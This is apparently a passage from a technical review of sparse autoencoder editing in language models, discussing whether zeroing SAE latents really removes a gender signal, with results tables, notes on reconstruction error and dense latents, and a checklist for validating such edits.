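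Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied latents that respond to one word and its variants, so the intended target is unusually clear. They surveyed 3.9 million latents in six models, then zeroed selected single-word latents at nearly every layer of five of the models. The table shows in how many layers this lowered the model's output score for the word significantly more than zeroing similarly active latents did. It also shows how often the word roughly kept its original rank in predictions read directly from the edited layer, meaning that its rank number at most doubled, with some leeway for words near the top.

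| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Word kept its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

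The drop was statistically significant in 178 of 208 layers, but the word usually kept its rank, and with LlamaScope it nearly always did. A statistically significant effect is therefore weak evidence that an edit has removed something.

Cho and colleagues attribute the high LlamaScope figures to how those SAEs were trained, but the difference could come from the models, because this part of the experiment used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models. Their comparison of two SAE families on the same Gemma models supports a more modest claim, that BatchTopK latents had a larger effect on later layers than GemmaScope latents for the same words. Their advice to repeat removal tests after switching SAEs seems right whatever the cause.

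An edit's effects also depend on the layer. Zeroing a latent in a late layer changed the word's output score 13 to 30 times as much as zeroing one in an early layer, but early edits disrupted the layers after them more. An early edit that barely changes the target word may therefore still have side effects elsewhere.

### Signal in the reconstruction error

Shi and colleagues report evidence from Engels and colleagues that the reconstruction error has structure, so adding it back could do more to preserve gender than if the error were random noise. A linear function of the embedding predicted the error's coordinates with an average R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE. Larger and smaller dictionaries tended to make large errors on the same inputs.

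Language models also use information in the error. Marks and colleagues found that removing errors from their circuits severely reduced performance when the errors were in the main stream of embeddings, and reduced it less when they were inside the attention and feed-forward layers.

Neither result shows how much of a spurious signal the error contains, but even a little could matter. If an SAE captures 82% of the gender signal, the other 18% stays in the error, and a retrained head can use it by giving it a larger weight. Discarding the error would damage other features. Applying a linear eraser to the error alone might be better, because it limits any damage to the part of the embedding that the dictionary missed.

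### Dense latents

Most SAEs also have some dense latents, which fire on more than about 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these are training failures by deleting their directions from Gemma-2-2B's embeddings and training a new SAE on the result. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Deleting the directions of equally many sparse latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents must reflect something in the embeddings.

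Latents that encode gender could fire on most biographies, because almost every biography reveals the person's gender. Filtering out frequent latents before an edit might therefore discard the most important ones. Kiepura and colleagues, for example, considered only latents that fired on 2–98% of documents.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, especially latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens. Zeroing only one latent in a pair probably leaves half the signal, as with separate latents for v and −v. Zeroing both nearly deletes the axis for every input, so the edit loses most of its selectivity.

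Some dense latents are also hard to label. Sun and colleagues found pairs of latents whose meaning seemed to depend on the text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the model's embeddings along these directions and asked another language model which topic the new text matched. The answer was unclear in about 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 53–80% when they came from other passages. A label based on a few biographies might therefore be wrong for others.

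### Checks for a careful editor

These checks need some examples labeled for gender and profession, including male nurses and female professors, even if the researcher chose the latents without labels. These examples should be separate from those used to choose the latents.

1. **Check the dictionary's sparsity.** If versions with different numbers of active latents exist, compare the average overlap between their decoder directions, and avoid any version where it rises sharply because too few latents are active.
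2. **Measure precision and recall.** Run the encoder on biographies of women and men within each occupation. This costs almost nothing and exposes latents that never fire. For the biographies that a gender latent misses, find out which latents fire instead, since one of them may have absorbed gender.
3. **Look for partners.** Search for other latents with similar or nearly opposite directions, including dense ones, and check the sign of every match.
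4. **Inspect what the edit subtracts.** Compare each decoder direction with the profession direction, estimated within each gender.
5. **Zero the latents one at a time and then together.** Add the reconstruction error back, and compare the results with those for random latents that fire about as often and as strongly. If the joint effect is much larger than the separate effects suggest, the latents are substitutes for one another.
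6. **Train new gender probes.** Use a linear probe and a small neural network within each occupation, first on the edited embeddings and then on the reconstruction error alone. The second test shows whether the missed signal lies outside the dictionary.
7. **Test all four groups, with the original head and a retrained one.** A loss that remains after retraining, especially among female nurses, suggests that the edit removed profession as well.
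8. **Test a task unrelated to profession** to look for wider collateral damage.
9. **Repeat the removal tests after any change of SAE or model.**
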